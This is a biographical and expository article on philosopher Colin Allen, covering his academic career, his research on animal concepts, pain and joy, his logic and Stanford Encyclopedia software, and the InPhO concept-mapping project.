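# Colin Allen: his career and his work on animal minds, reference works and machine ethics

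## Education and academic posts, 1982 to 2026

Colin Allen is a philosopher of science and of mind at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students of animal behaviour know him for *Species of Mind* (1997), in which he and the biologist Marc Bekoff discussed how scientists could study what animals think. People who work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) know him for *Moral Machines* (2009), in which he and the bioethics scholar Wendell Wallach asked how engineers might build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account. He has also programmed for the online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy since 1998, so many philosophers use his work without necessarily knowing it. According to his *Biographical Sketch*, Allen has written more than 120 research articles.

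### London and Los Angeles

At school in the UK, Allen was growing bored with the mathematics-heavy track he had chosen, and a teacher who noticed steered him to philosophy by way of logic. He recalled this in *Beaver Behavior and Bird Brains*, a John Templeton Foundation podcast episode from his Santa Barbara years. He already wanted to know how the mind works. He considered becoming a brain surgeon, but that looked like too much work. He also considered a graduate programme in comparative psychology, the study of behaviour across species, but thought himself underqualified. He took a BA in philosophy at University College London in 1982 and a PhD in philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1989.

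At UCLA, Allen was alongside Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who had made the news in 1980 with their work on vervet monkeys in East Africa. The monkeys responded differently to calls for different types of predator, even when no predator was around, so they seemed to learn what was coming from the call alone. Allen told the foundation that being around Seyfarth and Cheney drew him to animal minds. In an author note from the 1990s, Bekoff and Allen credit Marc Hauser instead. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since Hauser and Allen's first joint publication, in 1987, was a review of a book on primate signals.

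Allen's dissertation, *Attributing Intentional States to Animals* (1989), dealt with cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental capacities through their evolution and behaviour, chiefly in natural conditions. Philosophers call a state "intentional" when it is about something, as a belief or a signal is about what it represents, whether or not anything is done on purpose. Some had argued that attributing such states to animals poses a special difficulty because nobody can specify what an animal's belief is about. Allen replied that this claim lacks good support. He also argued that natural selection acts on what an animal's states are about, so a full evolutionary account of the animal has to mention them. He developed this argument in detail for vervet monkeys.

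Allen also studied computer science at UCLA. He told an interviewer in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that he belonged to the university's AI Lab, wrote software, and took many postgraduate courses, specialising in AI. In a May 2022 interview, Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, he recalled that neural networks became popular again midway through his time there, which gave him a "ground-floor seat". Researchers at the time had two quite different ways of building an intelligent program, and much of Allen's later writing assumes that the reader knows the difference.

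In rule-based AI, also called symbolic AI, a programmer writes down symbols that stand for things and rules for operating on them. For example, to build a program that sorts recordings of monkey calls by predator, the programmer decides which features count, such as pitch and length, and writes rules like "if the pitch is below this value and the call is shorter than that, label it *eagle*". Anyone can find out why the program chose a label by looking up the rule it applied. But the program learns little or nothing from its mistakes, and it can't label a call that fits no rule.

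A neural network gets no such rules. It consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f, so that its output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant that the network also learns. The weights start out random, and so the first answers are worthless. In training, the network labels a recording for which somebody has already supplied the right answer. A measure of error, E, compares the two, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller: w becomes w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of these corrections the network can often label calls that it has never met. What it has learned lies spread across all the weights, though, and nobody can simply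 read it off. Researchers had built simple networks in the 1950s. What changed in the mid-1980s was that backpropagation, a practical way to work out the corrections for a network with several layers, came into wide use.

Working systems often mix the two. Allen's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the master Go player Lee Sedol. Its programmers wrote the rules for legal moves in symbols, and the network learned only which moves were more likely to lead to a win.

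### Texas A&M and a year in Boulder

Allen taught philosophy at Texas A&M University from 1989 to 2004, starting as assistant professor and becoming associate professor in 1995 and full professor in 2000. In 2022 he told Carnegie Council that his early philosophical work had been about things other than AI, mainly animal cognition, and that he had done no explicit work on machines. His curriculum vitae suggests that this was an understatement. In 1993 and 1994 he gave talks to neural modelling societies in Texas on short-term sequential memory, roughly the ability to hold a series of items in order, and presented a neural network model of it at a biomedical engineering conference in Houston. In 1997 he and M. Dhagat published a web introduction to Lisp, a language used in much rule-based AI.

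He had also discussed animals and computers together in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, which he presented at a summer school in Aix-en-Provence in 1992 and published in 1995. He noted that philosophers argue on conceptual grounds about whether animals, computers or even people have states that are about anything. He proposed that cognitive scientists set this dispute aside and use the philosophers' theories as starting points for empirical work. He thought the most useful theories for that purpose would be those that do not treat humans as the standard.

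Allen wrote a textbook, *Logic Primer* (1992), with his Texas A&M colleague Michael Hand, and in 1995 he put interactive logic exercises on the web with another colleague, Chris Menzel. In 2000 he published a paper on artificial moral agents with the ethicist Gary Varner and a master's student, Jason Zinser. *Moral Machines* eventually grew out of that paper. He also wrote on animal pain and on consciousness with a later master's student, Adam Shriver. Allen lists psychologists and people from wildlife and fisheries sciences, as well as philosophers, among his graduate students from these years. Texas A&M gave him $1,435 in 1996 for a project called "Assessing cognition in pigs", and its Association of Former Students gave him a distinguished teaching award in 2000.

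The US National Science Foundation gave Allen a $56,000 fellowship for 1994-95 to work on philosophy and cognitive ethology at the University of Colorado, Boulder, where he was a research associate in the Department of Environmental, Population, and Organismic Biology. Bekoff taught at Boulder, and the two had published together since 1992. They published four joint papers in 1995 and *Species of Mind* in 1997. Allen's name is also on two studies of feeding in Steller's jays, from 1998 and 1999.

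### Indiana

In 2004 Allen moved to Indiana University, Bloomington. The university's *Colin Allen* describes an appointment split between the Department of History and Philosophy of Science and the Program in Cognitive Science.

A department of history and philosophy of science studies science itself. Its historians trace how a concept such as instinct got its current meaning, or how a method won acceptance. Its philosophers ask what counts as evidence for a claim and what an explanation has to supply. A cognitive science programme brings together psychologists, computer scientists, neuroscientists, linguists and philosophers from different departments to study minds. The pairing suited Allen's questions unusually well, because he could ask as a philosopher of science what would show that a dog is attending to something, and his colleagues and students in cognitive science knew how to measure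 it.

From about 2009, Alejandra Rossi, Francisco Parada and Allen developed DogCam to record visual attention in dogs. They combined an eye-tracker for the human partner with a head-tracker for the dog to study how the two attend to each other in a social exchange. Indiana University gave the project $10,000 in 2012, and Rossi received her doctorate in cognitive science and neuroscience in 2014. Allen was also on the core faculty of the university's Center for the Integrative Study of Animal Behavior from the start. He brought in postdoctoral researchers, including Michael Trestman, and the National Science Foundation gave $150,000 for Trestman's work with him on "assembling the tree of consciousness."

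Allen spent much of this period on administration. He ran graduate studies in history and philosophy of science from 2005 to 2008 and undergraduate studies in cognitive science from 2006 to 2010, and he directed the Cognitive Science Program from July 2011 to 2015. In 2015 he also became one of the leaders of a $3.2 million archaeological project on the evolution of human cognition at the Stone Age Institute in Bloomington, funded by the John Templeton Foundation. The project led him to think about the minds of human ancestors who lived two million years ago.

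The best known of Allen's Indiana students is Cameron Buckner, who finished his doctorate in philosophy in 2011. Buckner helped him build InPhO, which uses software to map the concepts of philosophy, and later wrote about both animal and machine minds. *Buckner Faculty CV* (Buckner, 2024) lists a paper on how deep neural networks form abstractions and another, "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds", that won the American Philosophical Association's article prize for younger philosophers in 2018. On the Templeton podcast, Allen used Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of inventing flattering stories about why humans act as they do and then carrying those stories over into thinking about other species.

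Carlos Zednik received his doctorate in cognitive science in the same year and wrote with Allen and David Landy about how people use perception to reason with symbols. Irina Mikhalevich works on animal minds. Allen lists her among his doctoral students, although her 2013 degree is from Boston University. In 2008 Indiana's graduate and professional students named Allen faculty mentor of the year.

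Allen was president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2008-09. In 2010 Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation gave him its research award, which honours a scholar's whole body of work to date, and he spent 2010-11 as a visitor at the Ruhr University in Bochum. Indiana made him a Provost Professor in 2010 by his own account, though the university gives the year as 2011.

The American Philosophical Association awarded Allen the Barwise Prize in 2013 for "significant and sustained contributions to areas relevant to philosophy and computing". The prize credits philosophers for lifelong efforts in this area, and the winner gives a talk at one of the association's meetings (American Philosophical Association, *Gualtiero Piccinini has won the 2018 Barwise Prize*, 2019). Allen gave his talk, "Computational Philosophy", in Vancouver in March 2015. The award's wording fits his encyclopedia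 and logic software at least as well as his work on machine ethics.

Allen's connection with China also dates from his time at Indiana. Xiaohong Wang spent 2007-08 there as a Fulbright scholar. In September 2008 Allen lectured at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which made him adjunct professor in 2013 and chair professor in 2015. He and Wang later used computers to study a large collection of ancient Chinese texts. In 2017 the Chinese Ministry of Education named him a Changjiang (Yangtze River) Scholar, and he held the chair until 2020. He quotes official reasons for his Humboldt and Barwise awards, but not for this one.

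### Pittsburgh and Santa Barbara

Allen gives two dates for the end of his time at Indiana. In his biographical sketch he dates his move to the University of Pittsburgh to 2017, but his curriculum vitae lists the Indiana professorship until 2018, overlapping with the new post. In April 2017 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced, in *Allen from Indiana to Pitt*, that he had accepted the Pittsburgh appointment, effective that autumn. Indiana gives 2018 as the end of his Provost Professorship. He most likely started work in Pittsburgh in late 2017 and kept his Indiana title until the following year.

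The University of Pittsburgh appointed him Distinguished Professor of History and Philosophy of Science. He was also a fellow of its Center for Philosophy of Science. The university's profile, *Colin Allen*, lists him as the department's webmaster and mentions ties to the digital studies programme and to the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition, which the university shares with Carnegie Mellon University.

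The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a fellow in 2020 for his contributions to the philosophy of science, of biology and of cognitive science, together with logic, computation and AI.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for much of his research from then on. In 2020 it gave $232,000 for a project on practical wisdom and intelligent machines. Its subject is how the designers and users of AI can recognise the limits of what they know about it. Brett Karlan came to Pittsburgh as a postdoctoral researcher to work on the project with Allen. In 2022 the foundation gave $600,000 for "Joyful by Nature", a study of joy in kea (a New Zealand parrot), dolphins and great apes, with partners in New Zealand, Scotland and the United States.

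His Pittsburgh students studied machines in use as well as theory. Dasha Pruss, who finished her doctorate in 2023, had a small university grant with Allen to examine how Pennsylvania judges use their discretion when a risk-assessment instrument for sentencing is available to them.

Allen moved to UC Santa Barbara in 2023 as Distinguished Professor, his first post in a philosophy department since he left Texas. As of July 2026 the university lists him as the department's chair and gives his specialities as philosophy of mind, cognitive science and philosophy of biology. He brought "Joyful by Nature" with him, and in 2024 the Templeton World Charity Foundation extended it with $499,000.

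On the Templeton podcast, he described two of his Santa Barbara students. One plans a dissertation on the concept of grief and how it applies to animals. The other wants to know in what sense an AI system can take part in moral decision-making. For example, if two people are discussing a moral choice and one brings in something from ChatGPT, how much should it count when neither knows where the system got it?

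## Work on animal minds

A dog that barks up at a tree may believe that a cat is hiding there, or it may only be reacting to a scent. The dog can't say which, so anyone who attributes the belief to it needs other grounds. The whole study of animal cognition depends on attributing such beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* describes the worry that if every cognitive system has beliefs and animals have none, then animals are not a proper subject for cognitive science.

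The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that animals have no beliefs. He held that a dog could not believe a cat went up a tree without having the concepts of a cat and a tree, and many other beliefs about both. The dog would also have to understand that a belief can be false, which Davidson thought required language. Allen wanted evidence of concepts that an animal could provide without language.

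### Concepts without language

*Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (Allen and Hauser 1991) begins with a well-known experiment on pigeons. In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck differently depending on whether a picture showed a tree. Some pictures showed only part of a tree, or a tree far away, and others showed things that resemble trees, such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons sorted the pictures well, and many researchers took this as proof that pigeons have the concept of a tree.

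Allen and Hauser argued that recognising an X is different from recognising something *as* an X. Someone who knows nothing about cars could learn to pick the distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor is. Someone who knows what a distributor does can recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a lookalike. Recognising something as an X requires a mental representation of X that doesn't consist only of how X looks, sounds or smells.

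Harvester ants illustrate the difference. They carry dead nestmates to the refuse pile, which probably helps to control disease, but they are responding to oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. If someone daubs a living ant with oleic acid, the others carry it out too. The ants normally pick out the dead, but Allen and Hauser saw no reason to say that they recognise a nestmate as dead. People use many signs of death and revise them. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, they no longer treat a missing pulse as proof of death.

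Allen and Hauser drew two predictions from this. An animal with a concept of death should be able to use what it learned from one kind of evidence when it meets a quite different stimulus. After it has been wrong, it should also change what it accepts as evidence. They proposed a thought experiment for each prediction.

For the first, a researcher records the distress calls of infant vervet monkeys. If an infant later dies, the researcher plays its call to the mother from a hidden speaker. Vervet mothers know their own infants' calls and normally look towards them. If the mother looks towards the speaker as usual, her response is not evidence of a concept of death. If she becomes agitated, she may be searching for an infant she thinks is nearby, or she may be startled to hear a dead one. It could help to compare a mother who saw a leopard take the infant with a female who knows only that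 it has gone, since the mother who saw the attack should be more startled. No response at all would be the most telling result, because young infants are rarely away from the group for more than an hour or two, and a mother who thought hers was missing ought to search.

The mother's silence is the hardest result to interpret, because she may not have heard the call or may have been too busy to react. Allen and Hauser admitted this, and they ruled out the obvious control, taking living infants away from wild mothers.

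Their other experiment would work with more species. A researcher gives one animal a drug that makes it appear dead, lets its companions react, and lets it wake up in front of them. Later the researcher drugs the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions stop treating these signs as death in both cases, but still react normally when they have seen an animal killed, they seem to distinguish death from its usual signs. If they learn only about the original animal, they might think that this individual is faking, or they might have no general concept of death. The authors conceded that trying this on young children would be unacceptable, although a comparison with them would be very useful.

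By 1999 Allen had turned the idea about revising evidence into a general test. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposed that it is reasonable to ascribe a concept of X to an animal when it meets three conditions:

1. It systematically tells some Xs from some things that are not X.
2. It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
3. It can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

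The argument depends on the animal detecting its own mistakes. If an animal takes a bush for a leopard and then notices the mistake, it must have compared its first judgement with something. Allen thought this had to be an internal standard, a representation of leopards that does not depend on what the animal perceives at that moment. He offered the conditions as evidence, not as a definition. Similarly, blood on a man's socks can be good evidence that he is a murderer, though it is not part of what "murderer" means and many murderers have no blood on their socks.

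Young vervets sometimes give an alarm call for the wrong animal, but they get better with age. They clearly meet the first condition, since even their early calls are not random. But their improvement does not show that they meet the other two. Adults might ignore the bad calls and respond to the good ones, and the young monkey could then learn by association without noticing its mistakes. Better evidence would be a young monkey that called, looked again and stopped before any other monkey reacted, and was then more careful with birds of that kind.

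Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states, have run into the same difficulty. They often give an animal a hard choice that it can decline, and check whether it declines when it is likely to be wrong. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues reviewed such work on apes, capuchins, macaques, a dolphin, pigeons and rats. They accepted that in some of the designs, simple associative learning could produce what looks like a feeling of uncertainty. Even a perfect result would not have satisfied Davidson, who would have denied that such an internal standard amounts to a concept. Allen's conditions can be tested, but the claim that an animal that meets them has a concept remains a philosophical one.

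### *Species of Mind* and the play bow

The zoologist Donald Griffin introduced the term "cognitive ethology" in the 1970s and urged biologists to study animal awareness. Critics replied that this would bring back the careless anthropomorphism that behaviourists had driven out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires could help researchers form hypotheses, but that descriptions at some other level, such as neurophysiology, would eventually replace it. In *Species of Mind*, Allen and Bekoff argued that intentional terms, such as "belief" and "desire", can have a lasting place in the science.

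Allen and Bekoff's case builds on the point from Allen's dissertation that evolutionary explanations have to mention what an animal's states are about. A description of a monkey's neurons alone, for example, leaves out what its state has to do with leopards. Allen and Bekoff therefore needed an account of content (what a state or signal is about) that doesn't presuppose language, and they took much of it from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her view, what a signal is about depends on its history. Vervets that ran up a tree when they heard a certain call survived more often because, often enough, there was a leopard. The call is therefore about leopards, even when a nervous monkey gives it at the sight of a bush. This allows for error, which would be hard for a theory based only on what triggers the call. On Millikan's theory, a simple animal can also send a meaningful signal without thinking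 about what others think.

Social play was a good test case. Dogs at play bite, chase and slam into each other, much as they do when they fight or hunt, so each dog needs some way to know that the other isn't serious. If playing required each dog to intend that the other recognise its playful intention, very few animals could play. Allen and Bekoff looked instead at the play bow, in which a dog crouches on its forelegs and keeps its rear in the air. On Millikan's account, the bow can mean roughly "this is play" if it evolved because it kept partners playing together, whatever the dog thinks about its partner's mind.

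If bows signal to a partner how to interpret other actions, they should cluster around the actions that are easiest to misread. In a study published in 1995, Bekoff analysed play in infant and adult dogs and in infant wolves and coyotes, and looked at what happened immediately before and after each bow. Bows tended to come just before or just after potentially alarming actions, especially a bite with a rapid side-to-side shake of the head, which canids also use to injure or kill. This is good evidence that bows help to keep play going, but weaker evidence about what the animals have in mind, since a dog could tend to bow around rough bites without understanding why it helps.

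The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson raised a more general objection in 1990. They argued that an animal's action is intentional only if it depends on a belief about what the action will bring about and a desire for that result. To test this, a researcher has to change what the action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result, and see whether the behaviour changes. In one experiment they cited, a food bowl moved away from a chick when it approached and came closer when it retreated, but the chicks kept running after the food. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that approaching food usually isn't intentional, even though it looks like a clear case of wanting something and knowing how to get it. They also held that only controlled laboratory experiments could settle such questions, which would have left field ethologists with little to contribute.

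Allen and Bekoff replied in 1995, disputing this reading of the laboratory results and arguing that field experiments could also bear on intentionality. Allen had already given part of an answer in his dissertation, where he argued that an animal's errors with things outside its normal range of experience do not count against ascribing intentional states to it. Food that runs away when approached is well outside a chick's normal range. The reply is fair, but if failures in strange conditions never count, a sceptic can ask which failures would. Heyes and Dickinson were also right that merely watching an animal seldom shows whether it is acting from belief or habit.

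In *Is anyone a cognitive ethologist?*, from 2004, Allen described a "sea change" towards seeing animals as cognitively complex individuals. He later told the John Templeton Foundation that many scientists now work both in the field and in the laboratory. He gave the example of Nicola Clayton's research on scrub jays, which bury food in the wild. Her experiments showed that the birds remember what they buried, where and when.

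### Animal pain

For pain, the question also has legal consequences. In *Animal Pain*, Allen (2004) noted that the US Department of Agriculture counted a procedure as painful if it would cause a human more than slight or momentary pain or distress. That rule can miss procedures that hurt animals and include ones that don't. An ultrasonic tone at 150 decibels might hurt a dog though no human can hear it, and a floor at 45°C would hurt a barefoot human but might not hurt a desert kangaroo rat.

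Allen's argument begins with nociception, the capacity to sense harmful stimuli. Leeches and sea snails have nerve cells specialised for it. Inferring conscious pain from nociception alone assumes the point in dispute.

The usual next step is to argue by analogy that animals probably feel pain as we do, because they resemble us in behaviour and in their nervous systems. Allen replied that a critic can match every similarity with a difference, and that without a theory nobody knows which similarities and differences matter. His colleague Gary Varner had drawn up a careful table of six relevant features across seven groups of animals. It showed firm evidence of nociceptors only in mammals and birds, yet scientists had also found them in frogs and a marine snail. The philosopher John Searle thought no inference was necessary, because he responds to his dog as a conscious being. Allen answered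 that this does not help to decide whether a snail is conscious, or persuade anyone who doubts that Searle's dog is.

He was just as critical of the opposite view. Peter Carruthers had argued that an experience is conscious only if the creature can think about its own experiences. He believed that this ability evolved so that our ancestors could read each other's minds, and that few if any other animals have it. Allen objected that people are conscious of far more than they need for mind-reading. Sight and hearing help a person interpret others, but the taste of sour milk or the feeling of an empty stomach hardly does. So Carruthers had not explained why people are conscious of such things, and his evolutionary story was too weak to show that animals lack consciousness.

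Allen himself proposed asking what conscious pain does for an animal that nociception can't do alone. Pulling away from harm and learning to avoid it are poor answers, because rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from the brain can do some of this too. When researchers gave such rats electric shocks to the hind legs, the spinal cord learned associations between stimuli. It even showed overshadowing, in which a more noticeable cue blocks learning about a less noticeable one, an effect that psychologists usually explain by attention. No signal from the shocks could reach the brain, so the rats almost certainly felt no pain from them. Withdrawal and simple learning are therefore poor evidence of conscious pain in any animal.

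Allen thought more demanding kinds of learning looked more promising. In one experiment on people, a tone came before a puff of air to the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, everyone could learn to blink at the tone, whether or not they had noticed the connection. When the tone stopped half a second or a full second before the puff, the people who learned were exactly those who could report how the two were related in time. Rabbits can also learn this delayed version. Allen took the result as a lead, though he noted that the experiment was not directly about pain. If people need awareness for a certain kind of learning, finding that kind of learning in an animal gives some reason to think the animal is aware.

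The weakness of this approach is that it bases a test for consciousness on what the spinal cord can't do, which new research may revise. In 2004 Allen wrote that operant learning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions, seems to require the brain. A year later, in *Deciphering animal pain*, he and three co-authors wrote that the spinal cord has a basic capacity for instrumental conditioning, which is the same kind of learning. Allen, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on animal consciousness, did not claim to know where the boundary falls.

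### Cognition without a definition

In *On (not) defining cognition*, Allen (2017) argued that scientists don't need to decide whether a severed spinal cord has cognition if it can learn. His main example was an even simpler system, *Salmonella* bacteria, which tumble at random but swim steadily when heading towards more of an attractive chemical. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland reasoned that a bacterium is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends. They raised the concentration on all sides at once. The bacteria stopped tumbling and swam off in whatever direction each had been facing, so they must have been comparing the present concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in quotation marks, but biologists have increasingly dropped the marks.

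Some philosophers want a "mark of the cognitive" that would exclude such cases. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa proposed that cognition requires representations whose content does not derive from anything else. Allen replied that these terms are no clearer than "cognition" itself. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and they study viruses without first deciding whether viruses are alive. In his view, "cognition" is an umbrella term, and researchers build and test models of the particular capacities it covers, such as memory or decision-making. He called his position "relaxed pluralism" and insisted that it does not let people call anything they like cognitive. For example, a model of how groups of neurons inhibit each other also fits how a swarm of honeybees chooses a nest site, but showing this took hard work.

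One objection is that people will now argue about what counts as "real" memory instead. Allen thought even that would be progress, because they could ask whether the same tested model explains both cases. This seems right for memory, but it would not help a regulator decide whether the law should protect an octopus. Perhaps that is why Allen looked for criteria for pain but declined to do so here.

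In 2022 Amalia Bastos, Alex Taylor, Rachael Brown and Allen recommended a way to make such comparisons, which they called signature testing. Most tests measure whether an animal or a machine can solve a problem, but different processes can produce the same solution. Signature testing instead compares patterns of errors, biases and limits. For example, people who judge at a glance which of two groups has more dots find 10 against 20 easy and 18 against 20 hard, because their accuracy depends on the ratio. If a bird's accuracy falls off in the same way, that is better evidence of a similar process than a high score would be. A program that counts every dot might score higher than both the people and the bird without showing this pattern. The method can't prove that two minds work alike, since different processes may also share a signature, but each additional match makes a coincidence less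 likely.

### Joyful by Nature

Allen's current project on animals is about joy. Scientists know much more about fear, he told the John Templeton Foundation, partly because they can produce it reliably and partly because it matters for treating people with anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Joy is harder to produce, because something that normally delights a person may have no effect on a bad day.

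Allen leads "Joyful by Nature" with Ximena Nelson, Alex Taylor, Erica Cartmill, Heidi Lyn and Vincent Janik, whose research covers kea, dolphins and great apes. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded the project since 2022, and Allen puts the 2024 extension at $813,000, including money already granted. In a 2023 paper, the team defined joy as an intense, brief response to an event. Joy in this sense is easier to study than general contentment because researchers know when to look for it.

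One of their methods is the "windfall" experiment. An animal does an easy task for a modest reward, such as a piece of chow for a chimpanzee or a sunflower seed for a kea. Then, without warning, the chimpanzee gets ten grapes, or the kea gets a dollop of peanut butter. The researchers record any immediate change in the animal's calls or movements, then test whether it has become more optimistic about a signal halfway between one that means something good and one that means something bad. They also run the experiment in reverse, giving a poor reward when the animal expects a good one, and kea have responded by knocking over the apparatus.

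The later test matters because a squawk at the sight of peanut butter might show only excitement about food. If the unexpected treat also changes how the animal judges something unrelated, it has probably altered the animal's mood. Sasha Winkler, Cartmill, Lyn and a colleague used similar logic in a study of bonobos published in 2025. The bonobos had learned that black boxes held food and white boxes did not. After hearing recorded bonobo laughter, they were more likely to approach grey boxes, as if they expected something good.

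The team has also gathered evidence from kea outside the laboratory. The birds seem to love playing in snow, and the team has found that they give a particular call more often on sunny days than on cloudy ones, other things being equal. Allen takes this as a sign that the weather gives them some pleasure. The inference depends on the team's view that kea use this call when they feel good, which is partly what the project set out to establish. In January 2026, UCSB Philosophy's *Philosophy Featured in Science News* (2026) announced that *Science News* had covered the project under the headline "Animals experience joy. Scientists want to measure it".

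## The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the InPhO project

In the 1990s, while writing about vervet monkeys and play bows, Allen taught logic at Texas A&M and built software for his students.

### Logic software

Allen's textbook with Hand, *Logic Primer*, reached its third edition in 2022. Logic students learn to prove a conclusion from premises one line at a time, and each new line has to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule. For example, a student who has "if P then Q" and P may write Q, but beginners often make the mistake of writing P when they have "if P then Q" and Q. Marking such proofs by hand is slow, but a computer can do it immediately because whether a step obeys the rule depends only on the form of the sentences.

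In 1995 Allen and Menzel made what Allen describes as the first interactive logic site on the web. Their programs for it, the Logic Daemon and Quizmaster, accompanied *Logic Primer*. In 1996 Texas A&M gave $5,000 for a web-based proof checker. They later built a similar site for another author's textbook, *The Power of Logic*. In 2001 the university gave a further $39,500 for computerised logic teaching. Because of the software, a journal also sent Allen an invitation that led to his work on machine ethics.

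### A dynamic reference work

The Stanford Encyclopedia began in 1995, when the philosopher John Perry suggested that the Stanford research centre he directed put a static dictionary of philosophy online. His colleague Edward Zalta developed the idea into a dynamic reference work, whose authors revise their entries continually while older versions stay archived and citable. Revision keeps the entries from going out of date as printed ones do, and scholars need the archive to check quotations from text that has since changed.

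According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a subject editor commissions each entry from a specialist, who submits a private draft through a password-protected page. Members of the editorial board referee the draft before it goes online. The author must then keep the entry up to date, and the editors referee every substantial revision. Software tracks who has work due and sends reminders. It also makes a fixed copy of the encyclopedia every quarter, and each entry links to its past versions so that readers can cite one that won't change.

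Allen, Nodelman and Zalta (2002) argued in *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that a reference work of this kind is much more than an encyclopedia on the web and has a far wider scope than an electronic journal. Whereas a journal publishes what people happen to submit and rarely updates it, the encyclopedia has to cover the whole subject, so hundreds of entries can be at different stages with different deadlines at once.

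Allen and Uri Nodelman, then a computer scientist at Stanford, joined the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in 1998 and wrote much of the software used to manage it. The software let authors upload files and edit entries through a browser. Allen and Nodelman also defined the states an entry can be in and the permitted moves between them, and built the tool that shows an editor the old and new text side by side with the changes highlighted. Allen was the principal programmer. He has been associate editor since 2001 and is also a subject editor. By the summer of 2023 the encyclopedia had nearly 1,800 entries and still had a very small staff.

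The encyclopedia is free to read, so it needs other funding. Allen helped to raise money in the early years, when the US National Endowment for the Humanities and the National Science Foundation were the main supporters. In 2002 the Mellon Foundation gave $43,000 for a consultant to write a business plan. The Endowment later offered $500,000 in matching funds through Solinet, a library network.

### His own entries

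Allen wrote entries for the encyclopedia before he programmed for it. According to a Swiss philosophy portal's bibliography, the first version of "Animal Consciousness" dates from 1995 and the first version of "Teleological Notions in Biology" from 1996.

Philosophers ask two main questions about animal consciousness: which animals have conscious experiences, and what those experiences are like. Someone could be sure that bats are conscious and still have no idea what it is like to find a moth by echo. The answer to the first question depends largely on the theory of consciousness. Few species are conscious on Carruthers's view, but many are if a conscious experience requires only the right kind of perception. Allen greatly expanded the entry in 2009 and again in 2014, when Trestman became his co-author.

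"Teleological Notions in Biology" is about biologists' use of the language of purpose. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and they seem to explain why animals have hearts by what hearts do. But a heart can't pump until it exists, so its pumping can't have caused it. One common answer is that a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that helped animals survive and reproduce. Drawing on Millikan, Allen and Bekoff used the same kind of history to explain what a play bow means. The philosopher Robert Cummins thought history was irrelevant to a part's function, which he defined as its current contribution to some capacity of the whole system.

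The two views disagree about whether a useful mutation has a function in the first animal to have it. On the historical view it has none yet, which seems odd if it is already saving the animal's life. Cummins can say that it has one, but his account may count too many effects as functions. For example, the sound of a heartbeat contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose disease, but few people would call that the sound's function. Jacob Neal joined Allen as co-author for a major expansion of this entry in 2019.

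### How InPhO maps philosophy

By 2008 the encyclopedia had more than 900 entries and nine million words, more than anyone could know well. Somebody still had to decide which entries should refer to which others, and update those decisions as authors revised their work. Allen, Buckner and the computer scientist Mathias Niepert therefore began the Indiana Philosophy Ontology project (InPhO), later renamed the Internet Philosophy Ontology project. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable map of the concepts in a field and the relations between them.

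Niepert, Buckner and colleagues (2009) explained in *InPhO* why the usual methods did not suit them. Building and maintaining an ontology by hand takes too much labour for a scholarly project with little money. Letting users attach whatever labels they like costs little, but the result may not meet academic standards. The team instead had software suggest relations between ideas and asked philosophers to judge the suggestions.

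The InPhO team started with a small, handmade map of philosophical ideas, grouped by subject. Philosophy of mind, for example, contains consciousness, intentionality and the philosophy of AI. Software then counted how often philosophical terms occur together in the encyclopedia, both within a sentence and within a whole entry. Counting across whole entries finds more connections, but it also pairs terms that have little to do with each other.

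To estimate how closely two terms are related, Allen, Niepert and Buckner, in *InPhOrmed Philosophy*, pointed to a widely used formula called the J-measure. Its standard form, for terms t₁ and t₂, is

J = p(t₁) × [ p(t₂|t₁) log₂( p(t₂|t₁) / p(t₂) ) + (1 − p(t₂|t₁)) log₂( (1 − p(t₂|t₁)) / (1 − p(t₂)) ) ].

Here p(t₁) and p(t₂) are the shares of all sentences that contain each term, and p(t₂|t₁) is the share of the sentences containing t₁ that also contain t₂. The part in square brackets measures how much finding t₁ in a sentence changes the odds of finding t₂ there. Multiplying by p(t₁) gives less weight to very rare terms.

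In an invented sample of 1,000 sentences, "connectionism" occurs in 20, "neural network" in 40, and both in 10. With "connectionism" as t₁ and "neural network" as t₂, p(t₁) is 0.02, p(t₂) is 0.04 and p(t₂|t₁) is 0.5, so J is about 0.027. If "virtue" occurs in 100 of the sentences, including two of the 20 that mention "connectionism", it occurs in a tenth of all the sentences and a tenth of those 20. J is then zero, because knowing that a sentence contains "connectionism" doesn't help predict whether it contains "virtue".

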